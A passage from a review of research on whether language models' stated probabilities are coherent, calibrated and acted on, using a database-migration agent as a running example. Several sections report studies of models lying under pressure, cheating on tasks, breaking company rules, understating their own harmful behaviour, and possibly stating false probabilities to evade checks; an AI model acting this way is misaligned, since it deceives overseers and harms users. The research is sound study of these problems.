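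It's tempting to credit newer models with the rest of the improvement. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) does report that larger and more capable models update more consistently, and o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much older than the models that Potash tested. However, none of these studies reran an earlier one's questions on newer models, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from easier questions. Andrews and Sarkar's ranking is a warning here. Their 15 models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the much older GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than any of them. (They note that the order might change with a different way of asking.)

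Whether a model reasons seems to matter more than how much it reasons. Turning reasoning on greatly changed the results for the protein task, but among models that were already reasoning, writing more made no visible difference.

### One forecaster or many?

Suppose a model gives a 0.2 probability of an outage in one session and a 0.7 probability of no outage in another. The two answers add up to 0.9, so a bettor could make a Dutch book against the pair. But each session might be coherent by itself, with the risk at 0.2 in the first and 0.3 in the second. On this view, the incoherence that researchers find across sessions is only disagreement, like that between two human experts, which doesn't make either of them irrational.

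Filbry and colleagues lean towards the view that models contradict themselves across conversations because no shared picture of the world carries over from one conversation to the next, and not because they can't apply the basic rules of probability. The good results within one conversation support the second part of this view, that the models can apply the rules.

The comparison with two experts has a weakness. Experts disagree because they know different things or weigh them differently, but two sessions of one model have the same parameters and, in these experiments, the same evidence. Only the question differs. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question to GPT-OSS-120B in fresh sessions, it nearly always gave the same answer. If the contradictions came from differences between sessions, the answers to a repeated question should have varied about as much as the answers to related questions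 conflicted. The contradictions come from the consistent effect of a question's wording on the model's answer, so the model looks more like one forecaster who can't remember its previous answers than like many forecasters.

A single conversation also doesn't reveal what the model "really" believes. Gemini put the probability of a blockade of Taiwan at 35% in one session and the probability of no blockade at 88% in another. If someone asked both questions in one conversation, and Gemini subtracted its first answer from 100% to get its second, the two answers would be coherent in either order. But Gemini would put the risk of a blockade at 35% if the blockade question came first and at 12% if it came second.

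Experiments point to the same problem. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models judged whether a man or a woman was the doctor, before and after learning who had performed surgery, and the order of the questions strongly affected their answers. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, its probabilities drift, then eventually settle. The model learns nothing new between answers, so a coherent forecaster in its place would have no reason to change its probabilities.

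Some researchers avoid the word "belief" or use it narrowly. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how much models change their judgments to please users, uses it only for the probabilities a model states, and doesn't assume that these match anything inside the model. Incoherent answers may still express beliefs, though. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can truthfully hold incoherent beliefs, as people often do. And if the Bayesian Sampler theory is right, coherent probabilities may underlie incoherent answers.

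For an operator, most of this matters less than whether someone relies on the answers together. Andrews and Sarkar used separate sessions because people use these models that way, with different users asking questions in sessions that have no access to each other. If a company estimates the risk of migrating in one session and the risk of waiting in another, then acts on the comparison, it is treating the sessions as one forecaster. A contradiction between them is then a fault in the system, even if neither session contains a mistake on its own.

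Sessions should agree only if they have the same information, as copies made from one frozen state of an agent do. A midnight session that includes the evening's traffic data may properly disagree with a noon session, and an operator who scored the two together would mistake the effect of new evidence for incoherence.

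## How accurate are agents' forecasts about their own actions?

Agents are usually too optimistic about their own work. In coding experiments, they expected to solve far more tasks than they did, and their forecasts barely distinguished the tasks they solved from the ones they failed. Most of this research scores forecasts against outcomes. Only a few experiments have tested whether an agent's forecasts are coherent over time, and none tested its forecasts about alternative actions.

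### Worlds that researchers can replay

In a simulation, researchers can go back and try a rejected action. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested 24 language models on a simulated city, a strategy game and an epidemic. They ran a world up to a chosen moment, saved it, and described it to the models in a written report. They then replayed the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens estimates its true probability to within about three percentage points.

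The same replays give conditional probabilities. If a civilization in the strategy game captures a rival's city in 200 of the 1,000 replays and later leads the game in 120 of those 200, its probability of leading given the capture, P(O | A), is 0.6. This probability is high partly because strong civilizations capture more cities. To find P(O | do(A)), researchers have to change the saved world themselves and replay it with and without the change.

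In the strategy game, the models made a forecast, learned one true fact about the future and forecast again. When the fact shifted the true probability by more than five percentage points, they revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how much to revise them, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

Much of the error in the agents' updated forecasts was already present before they received the new fact. The updated forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.119 relative to the true probabilities, or a typical miss of about 34 percentage points. A forecaster that started from the true probability and ignored the new fact would have had a mean squared error of 0.015.

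The epidemic tested an imposed action. The models forecast how many of 5,000 simulated people would catch a disease over the next 20 or 40 days, supposing that a given share of them received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, which had an error score of 2.86:

| Share vaccinated | Models' average error score (lower is better) |
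|---|---|
| 25% | 1.08 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.34 |

The outcome of vaccinating 90% of people is probably the easiest to forecast because the epidemic dies out. In the most infectious world, each case would infect 3.9 others if nobody were immune, and 90% vaccination cuts that to below 0.6. Forecasting takes more calculation when vaccination only slows the spread. More capable models also did better. Lee and colleagues requested the lowest reasoning setting each model supported, so the same models might do better at higher settings.

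In the simulated city, every model overestimated the probability of rare disasters. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% for events whose true probability averaged 1.5%. If the database agent has the same bias, its forecasts could be coherent even though every outage risk is several times too high.

In all these worlds, the models were onlookers. They never had to predict the results of something they were about to do.

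### Will the agent finish the job?

Kaddour and colleagues, whose method of stopping agents in mid-task came up earlier, gave coding agents 100 repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a set of large software problems. A separate copy of the same model forecast whether the agent would succeed. The table shows the average forecast at each stage:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
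| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Tasks actually solved** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Every model did worse than that, both before and after the work, and Gemini's forecasts before the work scored 0.77.

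An operator could subtract a constant excess of optimism, but forecasts that don't distinguish good work from bad are harder to correct. Researchers measure how well forecasts make this distinction with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5. The three models scored between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it, even though they could then read the finished code. With only 100 tasks, the difference between the two stages could be due to chance.

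Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In a task involving a web browser's dark mode, the forecaster gave the agent a 45% chance of success before it started, because it doubted that the agent could find the right name for a setting. After seeing the finished code, the forecaster gave 82%, but the code failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped in some cases. The ordinary reviewer approved a one-line change to a library catalogue program and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would drop the new information, and gave it 25%. The code failed. But when told to look for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts about as much for working code as for broken code, so the operator would have done better to rescale its ordinary forecasts.

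In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the agents themselves for forecasts instead of using a separate reviewer. On 1,140 short Python problems, every model expected to solve more than it did, though most did better than chance at predicting which ones they would solve. In a second experiment, each model faced nine problems in a row, chosen so that it could solve half of them on average, and was told the results of its earlier attempts. Some models became less confident as the failures accumulated, but no model's average forecast fell to 50%.

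In a third experiment, agents worked on 499 software repairs and gave a forecast after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment Claude Opus 4.5 had become less confident. Barkan and colleagues found that the Sonnet models quickly became confident of success on the repairs they would complete, and then slowly became confident of success on the ones they would fail.

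The two experiments used different tasks and models, and differ in too many other ways to establish which pattern is typical. The Sonnet models judged their own work in the same conversation, while the second copy of Opus read another agent's record under instructions that mentioned "signs of confusion". Newer models have since replaced all of these models, and the size of the errors may well have changed.

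### Training an agent to expect failure

Agents can learn to make better forecasts if their training rewards it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household chores in a text game. Before each step, the agent writes down its confidence c that the whole attempt will succeed. Once the attempt ends, each step earns a reward of

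1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned upside down, so an honest forecast earns the most on average.

The training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. This error is the average gap between confidence and success rate across ten bands of forecasts. The trained agent's forecasts showed from the first step which chores it was likely to fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same chore.

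That weakness is serious when agents forecast the outcomes of their own actions, because an agent choosing between two actions is comparing ways of doing the same task, and knowing that the task is hard doesn't help it choose. An agent's forecasts could be well calibrated across a thousand database migrations without helping it decide whether to migrate tonight or tomorrow.

Hathidara also shows that a forecaster can easily get a good score without understanding the work. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 on the household chores, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79. Long attempts tend to fail, so a forecaster can score well by lowering its forecast of success as an attempt goes on. After Hathidara removed the effect of step number and output length, the trained model scored 0.63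 and the untrained one 0.53.

### One step ahead

Forecasting a single step is a narrower problem, and running the step immediately shows whether the forecast was right. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents to write a forecast before every action, stating whether the action's check will pass, fail or give no result, and whether the command will finish without an error. The agent also marks each forecast "trust" or "abstain".

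The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved its forecast accuracy from 44% to 69% during training, counting only steps where a check passed or failed. Its code also improved during training, which may explain some of the rise, because an agent that tends to forecast "pass" will be right more often if more checks pass.

These forecasts contain no probabilities, so most coherence checks don't apply to them, but the trust label implies a rough probability. A correct trusted forecast receives a reward of α, and a wrong one receives a penalty of α × q / (1 − q), where q is a target accuracy. If q is 0.75, the penalty is three times the reward, so trusting a forecast has a positive expected reward only if the forecast is more than 75% likely to be correct.

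Ge and colleagues also used the forecasts to compare alternatives. If the agent abstains or expects a failure, it can propose three other actions, forecast the result of each, and carry out the one that looks best. This raised the share of software problems solved from 46.2% to 48.6% for the medium-sized model and from 57.2% to 57.8% for the largest. Only the chosen action runs, so the forecasts for the rejected ones are not checked.

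Predicting even one step ahead is difficult when the outcome depends on other people's decisions. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at the same time. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on predicting the next position on the board. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the whole board correctly 65% of the time when it was given every player's orders, but only 21% of the time when it was given just its own player's orders.

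Ni and colleagues write the harder problem as a law of total probability. The probability of a position, given the agent's own orders, is

Σ P(others' orders | own orders) × P(position | everyone's orders),

added up over everything the other players might do. The 65% shows that the model had learned a good deal about the second factor. Most of the difficulty lay in the first.

An agent that planned its moves in games simulated by the fine-tuned models or by GPT-6-Sol therefore succeeded more often in those games than in the real one. When the researchers replayed the simulated games' plans in the real game, those plans succeeded far less often than plans made in the real game.

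Choosing the action with the highest forecast made the overestimate worse. As the agent considered more candidate orders, the model's predicted gain for the top-ranked order kept growing, while the real gain hardly changed. Some of this would happen to any imperfect forecaster. Suppose ten plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the agent's forecasts are unbiased but typically miss by ten percentage points. The agent will pick the plan it overestimates most, and its forecast for that plan will be about 65% on average. All ten forecasts can be coherent, so a coherence check wouldn't detect the overestimate.

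The models were also poor at predicting the results of orders that the player never gave. Ni and colleagues changed a player's orders and compared the predictions. When the change made no difference to the next position, the fine-tuned models still predicted a difference more than half the time. Giving them the other players' orders cut these errors to about a third, which suggests that the models had assumed different moves by the opponents for each version of the player's orders. An agent comparing "migrate" with "wait" could make the same mistake by assuming a busy night for one and a quiet night for the other.

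### Should a forecast be expected to fall?

Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 0.58 to 0.17 between the first and last quarters of its work. This drop would be incoherent if the agent had expected it, since a forecaster that expects to become less confident should already be less confident.

Coherent forecasts have the *martingale property*, which means an agent's current forecast must equal the average forecast it expects to have later. The agent can expect its forecast to change, but not to rise or fall on average. This follows from the law of total probability. If the agent is about to run a test, its current probability of success must equal the average of its probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is.

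The words "by the agent's own lights" make all the difference. Take an invented agent that gives itself a 0.58 chance of success when only 27% of its attempts succeed. It knows, correctly, that a certain test passes in 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. By Bayes' theorem, its forecast will be 0.86 after a pass and 0.15 after a failure:

| | Test passes (forecast becomes 0.86) | Test fails (forecast becomes 0.15) | Average later forecast |
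|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent expects | 60.6% | 39.4% | 0.58 |
| What actually happens | 38.9% | 61.1% | 0.425 |

This agent is perfectly coherent, but its forecast falls by about 15 percentage points on average because it started out too optimistic and the evidence keeps turning out worse than it expected. So the decline in Opus 4.5's forecasts doesn't prove that they were incoherent.

Excessive optimism at the start can't be the whole explanation. If the invented agent had started at the correct 0.27, its later forecasts would also have averaged 0.27. Starting higher would raise every later forecast, so the average could approach 0.27 but not fall below it. Opus 4.5's average fell to 0.17, although 27% of the tasks succeeded, so it must also have misread the evidence or contradicted itself. Kaddour and colleagues found that Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 0.46 on tasks that succeeded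 and 0.38 on tasks that failed, which suggests that it was treating normal programming difficulties as signs of failure.

An operator can still tell from such a drift, before any outcomes are known, that some of the forecasts are miscalibrated. The average of calibrated forecasts equals the success rate, which for a fixed set of tasks is the same whether someone asks early or late. Two calibrated sets of forecasts must therefore have roughly the same average. Averages of 0.58 and 0.17 can't both be right, and neither can the 0.17 and the 0.61 that Opus 4.5 gave after seeing the finished code. The drift doesn't show which forecasts are wrong, and in Opus 4.5's case all of them were.

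### Letting the model supply its own evidence

A test for incoherence requires the evidence to appear as often as the forecaster expects. *From Drift to Coherence* meets this requirement by having a model generate the evidence itself.

The researchers tell a model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, to answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each new answer depending on the ones before it. The model's output includes its exact probability for every option at every turn, so the researchers don't have to ask how confident it is. They repeat the process many times and average each option's probability at each turn. If the martingale property holds, the average probability of option B should be the same at the tenth answer as at the first. Because the model draws every answer from its own probabilities, new information from outside can't explain a change in the average.

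The drift mentioned in the previous section lasted for roughly five answers, and then the averages stabilized. The martingale property requires a stable average, but a stable average doesn't prove that the property holds, because upward drifts in some sequences could cancel out downward drifts in others.

Showing the model five of its own independent answers beforehand reduced the drift and improved its Brier score on all three sets of questions, but calibration didn't always improve. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 50% to 78%, while calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20.

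Something similar should be possible for an agent in the middle of a job, although nobody appears to have tried it. The operator would ask the agent to write perhaps 50 possible results of its next test, in proportion to how likely it considers them. The operator would then give each result to a fresh copy of the agent, presented as real, and ask the copy to forecast the outcome of the job. If the agent's own current forecast is 0.58 and the copies' forecasts average 0.40, the agent has contradicted itself, whatever the real test shows. The copies must not realize that the results are invented, and using only 50 results leaves some sampling error.

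The closest published test on working agents is in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Five models chose batches of experiments on proteins, catalysts and other materials, and the researchers looked up the results in existing data. A second model estimated from each agent's reasoning how likely the agent thought each ingredient was to be part of the best recipe. For all five models, high probabilities tended to fall at the next step and low ones tended to rise, which is a sign of overreacting to new results.

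Measurement noise alone can make an agent seem to overreact. Suppose the agent's real probability stays at 0.5, but the measurements scatter between 0.4 and 0.6. After a measurement of 0.6, the next one will be lower on average, and after 0.4 it will be higher, even though the agent never changed its mind. Akke and colleagues corrected for this noise and still found overreaction. But the results came from real experiments, so a coherent agent with mistaken expectations about chemistry could also have failed the test.

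*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests how closely models playing strategic games follow Bayes' theorem when they update their beliefs about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy. They follow it less closely as the interaction goes on, which is discouraging for long agent tasks.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* includes a more direct check, also based on the law of total probability, which compares a model's probability for an outcome with the average of the probabilities it gives when it has further information. But the paper's main test assumes that the model's action carries no information about the outcome beyond the stated probability. That assumption would make little sense if the action caused the outcome, as it can when an agent decides whether to migrate a database.

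The simulated worlds would be a good place to fill this gap, since they already provide true probabilities for imposed actions. An earlier paper on the same benchmark, also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), suggests future work to check whether a model's forecasts under several conditions obey the laws of probability. The later paper reports no such check.

### Do models know what they will choose?

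The law of total probability also requires an act probability, which is the agent's probability that it will take a given action. Philosophers debate whether an agent can have such a probability while deliberating, but experiments can still show whether the act probabilities that models output are accurate.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine tests. One test, for example, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, on each of many school and university subjects. Other tests covered lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking a company's rules. The researchers then asked the models to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no relation:

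| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction for itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions for *themselves*, averaged | 0.35 |
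| Other models' actual behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

A model seems to predict its own behavior from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Larger, newer models were no better at predicting themselves.

In two tests of agents following a company's policies, where the models' behaviour differed most, a model's predictions for itself were more accurate than its predictions for AI agents in general, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 against −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' predictions for themselves matched that model's behaviour about as well overall (0.24 and 0.21), so even this is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

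Earlier experiments were more encouraging. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour (described in Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models had learned to give the features of a choice random weights, which could not be guessed from general knowledge. When asked about these weights in a fresh session, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their actual choices.

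Critics reply that training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then looked up. For an operator, it hardly matters whether the model looked the answer up, as long as the answer is right. A bigger practical problem is that all the successful models had special training. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that kind of behaviour, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before.

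Act probabilities can be checked for coherence too, using two questions from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026). The first asks a model for its probabilities of taking each of two actions in an ethical dilemma. The second asks it to predict the probabilities it will give after reasoning step by step. If both questions are about the same final choice, the martingale property requires the answers to match. A model that answers 0.5 now but predicts it will answer 0.9 after reasoning is either incoherent about its own choice or took the first question to be about acting on impulse.

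An agent's forecast of its own action can also be wrong in a way that no coherence check reveals. Blandfort and Pawar found that models understate their own bad behaviour. The probabilities they gave for their own harmful behaviours averaged 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. Suppose the database agent gives a 1% chance that it will delete an old backup to free up space, when it would really do so 16% of the time. If it multiplies everything correctly from there, its overall probability of losing data will be coherent but far too low. The operator would get a better estimate by running a hundred copies in a sandbox and counting how many delete the backup.

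## Do agents act on the forecasts they state?

A coherence check tests an agent's stated forecasts, but an operator usually cares about how the agent acts. Suppose the database agent gives coherent forecasts of an outage, then decides whether to migrate by copying what an engineer did last time. The operator would learn nothing from the check about the agent's next decision. Incoherent forecasts would also be harmless if no choice depended on them.

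A single odd choice is weak evidence that an agent isn't acting on its stated forecast, because the choice may reflect unusual preferences. An agent that puts the risk of an outage at 1% and still refuses to migrate may just care a great deal about outages. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* avoids this problem by identifying patterns of choice that conflict with the stated probabilities no matter what the agent prefers.

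### Choices that no preferences can explain

The test needs an uncertain fact that the agent's choice can't change, such as whether tonight is busy. On each of many nights, the operator asks one copy of the agent how likely the night is to be busy, and asks another copy, in a separate session, whether to migrate. Later the operator finds out which nights were busy.

The agent's utility function may assign any value to each of the four combinations of action and fact. The agent may also choose with some randomness, or favor one action out of habit. But the four values must stay the same from night to night. Otherwise, one could explain any choice by supposing that the agent valued making it that night.

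Suppose the agent migrates on 90% of the nights when it states 0.2, on 10% when it states 0.5, and on 90% when it states 0.8. Expected utility is a weighted average, so the advantage of migrating over waiting changes linearly with the probability. At 0.5 it is exactly halfway between its values at 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that migrates more often when migrating looks better should therefore migrate on about 90% of nights at 0.5, not 10%, whatever its four utilities are.

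Choices can also reveal information that the forecast leaves out. Suppose the agent states 0.5 on 100 nights:

| | Busy nights | Quiet nights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent migrates | 10 | 40 |
| Agent waits | 40 | 10 |

The forecast is calibrated, since half the nights are busy. But if the agent's choice depended only on the 0.5 forecast and some randomness, it would migrate equally often on busy and quiet nights. It must have used information about the night that its forecast didn't reflect. Someone predicting busy nights from the 0.5 forecast alone would get a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who also saw the agent's choice could predict 0.2 after a migration and 0.8 otherwise, and would score 0.16, which is 36% lower.

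The researchers prove that if the choices pass both tests, some nearly rational agent that really held the stated probabilities could have made them. They also point out that a sophisticated agent could state false probabilities and make choices that match them, and the tests wouldn't detect the deception.

### What the medical tests found

The researchers gave three models 200 cases in each of four diagnostic tasks, and ran GPT-5 at two reasoning settings. The models stated the probability of a condition and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The table shows how much adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition. The reduction would be about zero if the stated probability already reflected all the information behind the model's choice.

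| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Infant fever | Diabetes | Average | Tasks where choices clearly moved with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

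In a formal statistical test, the agents' choices contained information that their forecasts lacked in all 16 combinations of model and task. Recalibrating the forecasts didn't fix this. But the amount of missing information was usually small, and in several cases knowing the choice didn't improve the predictions at all. The error bars are too wide to rank the top three rows reliably.

The models did better on the other condition, that choices should move consistently with the forecasts. Only Llama 4 Scout clearly broke it, on the fever task. The result was unclear in six other combinations of model and task, where the choices were compatible with the condition but didn't confirm it.

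### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, although Wilder worked on both studies. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each task, every model answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases. It gave a numerical probability in one answer, a rougher judgment of likelihood in two, and a decision in the other 13.

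They then assumed that all 16 answers in each case depended on one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

A single stated probability predicted nearly as well as the full set of answers. For the best models, it achieved over 90% of the full set's above-chance performance. For example, if the full set ranks 95% of pairs correctly and chance is 50%, a single probability with 90% of the above-chance performance ranks 90.5% correctly.

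Smolin and Wilder also tested whether models choose differently when the same decision is worded differently. In one version, they told a model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, they told it that missing a case was four times as bad as a needless test. In the third, they offered it a bet that gained four points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. In all three versions, the better choice is "yes" when the probability is above 20%. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in this comparison, responded to all three versions in almost the same way.

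### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement is about how large a failure must be to matter. The medical study tested whether a model's choices contain any information that its forecast doesn't, while Smolin and Wilder measured how much of a model's behaviour one number can predict. A number can predict most choices and still miss some of the information in them. In *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder describes strong models as "pretty close (though not 100%)" to meeting the conditions in the medical study.

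The measures also differ in how much mismatch they allow between a model's stated forecasts and its actions. Smolin and Wilder fit a separate decision threshold for most of their results. A model that says 60% but turns down a bet that pays two to one, which is worth taking above 33%, can still count as having a belief, as long as it accepts more often when its belief is stronger. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict the model, but less reassuring for an operator who wants the agent to act on a stated 60% as a 60% chance.

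They ran their own version of the missing-information test and found only small violations for capable models. However, they estimated each model's belief from all 16 answers, including the decision under test. In the 100-nights example, this estimate would be lower on the nights when the agent migrated, because the migration itself would count as evidence of its belief. The estimate would therefore include some of the information missing from the stated 0.5.

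The range of cases matters too, because it's easy to predict different choices for a patient with a 2% risk and one with an 80% risk. The medical test in effect compares cases with the same stated probability, which only the missing information can distinguish. An agent could do well on the easy comparisons and still base its close decisions on something it never stated. Finally, Smolin and Wilder included newer models, and results improved with model capability.

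### Deciding whether to attempt a task

In these experiments, the models judged patients, players and other people's studies. Barkan and colleagues came closer to testing forecasts about a model's own actions, using sequences of nine programming problems. The model could accept or decline each problem as a contract that paid $1 for working code and cost $1 for faulty code. The models overestimated their chances of success, but their decisions could still be rational given those estimates.

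For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold in the stated chance of success above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. The threshold could change with the model's profit so far. Such thresholds matched nearly all of every model's decisions. They also show how a model weighs gains against losses. If a model that has earned nothing is indifferent at a 60% chance of success, losing a dollar matters 1.5 times as much to it as winning one (0.6/0.4). All the models gave losses more weight than gains. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although its forecasts had fallen only a little.

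Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and attribute the poor ones to the forecasts. Their evidence that the decisions were rational is weaker than it looks. The model wrote its forecast and then its decision on the same line, so it could have chosen the decision to fit the forecast. A model that accepted every contract regardless of its forecast would also fit a threshold of zero perfectly. Barkan and colleagues also checked that each model's utility rose with profit, but their calculation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1.

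Other experiments suggest that models don't always act on the confidence they state. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering is better than abstaining only above 90% confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models keep answering under heavy penalties when they should abstain, and lose far more points than they would by following their own stated confidence.

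Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user. The stated confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. An operator who found that an agent acts on its forecasts would therefore still have to check that the forecasts are accurate.

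### Betting against one's own forecast

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports the least favourable results. The researchers asked seven models for the probabilities of real future events, then showed them the market's probability and had them bet. A model whose forecast is 60% when the market's is 40% should bet that the event will happen. No model bet in the direction its forecasts implied more than 79% of the time in any setup, and GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than not.

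Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. Their bets were also stable, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.9 between bets made under two payoff rules. Something other than the stated forecast was consistently guiding the bets.

The models saw the market's probability only when they bet, which is a fault in the design. A sensible forecaster who had said 60% might move towards the market's 40% after seeing it, and so bet less. But moving towards 40% is no reason to bet that the event *won't* happen, so this fault doesn't easily explain bets in the wrong direction.

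Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded which answers they defended. On a scale where 1 means that a model always defends its more confident answers more often, and −1 means the reverse, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 when the researchers estimated its confidence from the probabilities of its output words, but 0.59 when they used how often it repeated an answer. So a poor measure of a model's beliefs can make it appear to ignore them. Pal and colleagues accept this as one explanation, but think it equally plausible that there is no fixed belief to measure.

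### Where the link breaks

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* distinguishes between two possible failures. A model may form a poor belief from what it observes, or it may fail to act on a good one. In the simplest game, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The researchers asked the model what it believed about the opponent. They also trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model, to predict the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activity.

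The probe's estimates were usually more accurate than the models' stated beliefs, so those beliefs left out some of the information the models had. The models' actions used even less of it. Playing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the models' actual play in about 95% of games, and Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Playing the best reply to the models' stated beliefs would also usually have earned more, so the models often failed to choose the better action even by their own account.

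Putting the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices a great deal but didn't reliably raise their earnings, partly because the models favoured one of the letters that labelled the actions. The models also had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, which makes this a harsh test. An agent that reasons through its options first might use its beliefs better.

### Can a coherence check stand in for a check on the agent?

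It can do so only partly, because coherence and acting on one's forecasts are separate properties. The medical study also tested the law of total probability, and models that did well on the choice tests didn't necessarily do well on that one. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B came closest to Bayes' theorem of the seven models that Pal and colleagues tested, yet by the same measure of confidence it was the worst at defending its more confident answers. (Those were different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

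Relying on coherence is most justified when a capable model makes a single, self-contained decision. A stated probability then reflects most of what drives the choice, so a contradiction between two forecasts is likely to affect what the model does. Evidence for long tasks is missing. Smolin and Wilder leave everything beyond one-off decisions to future work, and Barkan and colleagues did not separate the forecast from the choice.

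An operator can fill some of this gap by giving the decision to extra copies of the frozen agent. Suppose the agent puts the risk of an outage at 0.05 if it waits on either of two nights, at 0.2 if it migrates on the first night, and at 0.1 if it migrates on the second. The nights are alike in everything else the agent cares about, but most copies migrate on the first and wait on the second. Each night's forecasts are coherent, but a utility function can explain these choices only if the agent prefers migrating with an outage to migrating without one.

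The copies should split off after the agent has reasoned about the decision. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for probabilities repeatedly after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model had written. Forecasts generally predicted choices better when both followed from the same reasoning, so a forecast from a fresh session may not be the one the agent acts on.

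## Does breaking a forecast into parts make it more coherent?

Breaking a forecast into parts can mean computing the answer from separate forecasts, asking related questions in one session, or telling a model to follow a procedure. Computing the answer makes the forecasts obey one law of probability automatically. In experiments, asking closely related questions together removed most of the incoherence. Telling models how to forecast mostly didn't help, and sometimes did harm. None of these methods reliably makes forecasts more accurate, and nobody appears to have tested them on agents' forecasts about their own actions.

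### Coherent by construction

The database agent puts the probability of an outage at 0.20 if it migrates. To check this, the operator asks for three more forecasts, all supposing a migration:

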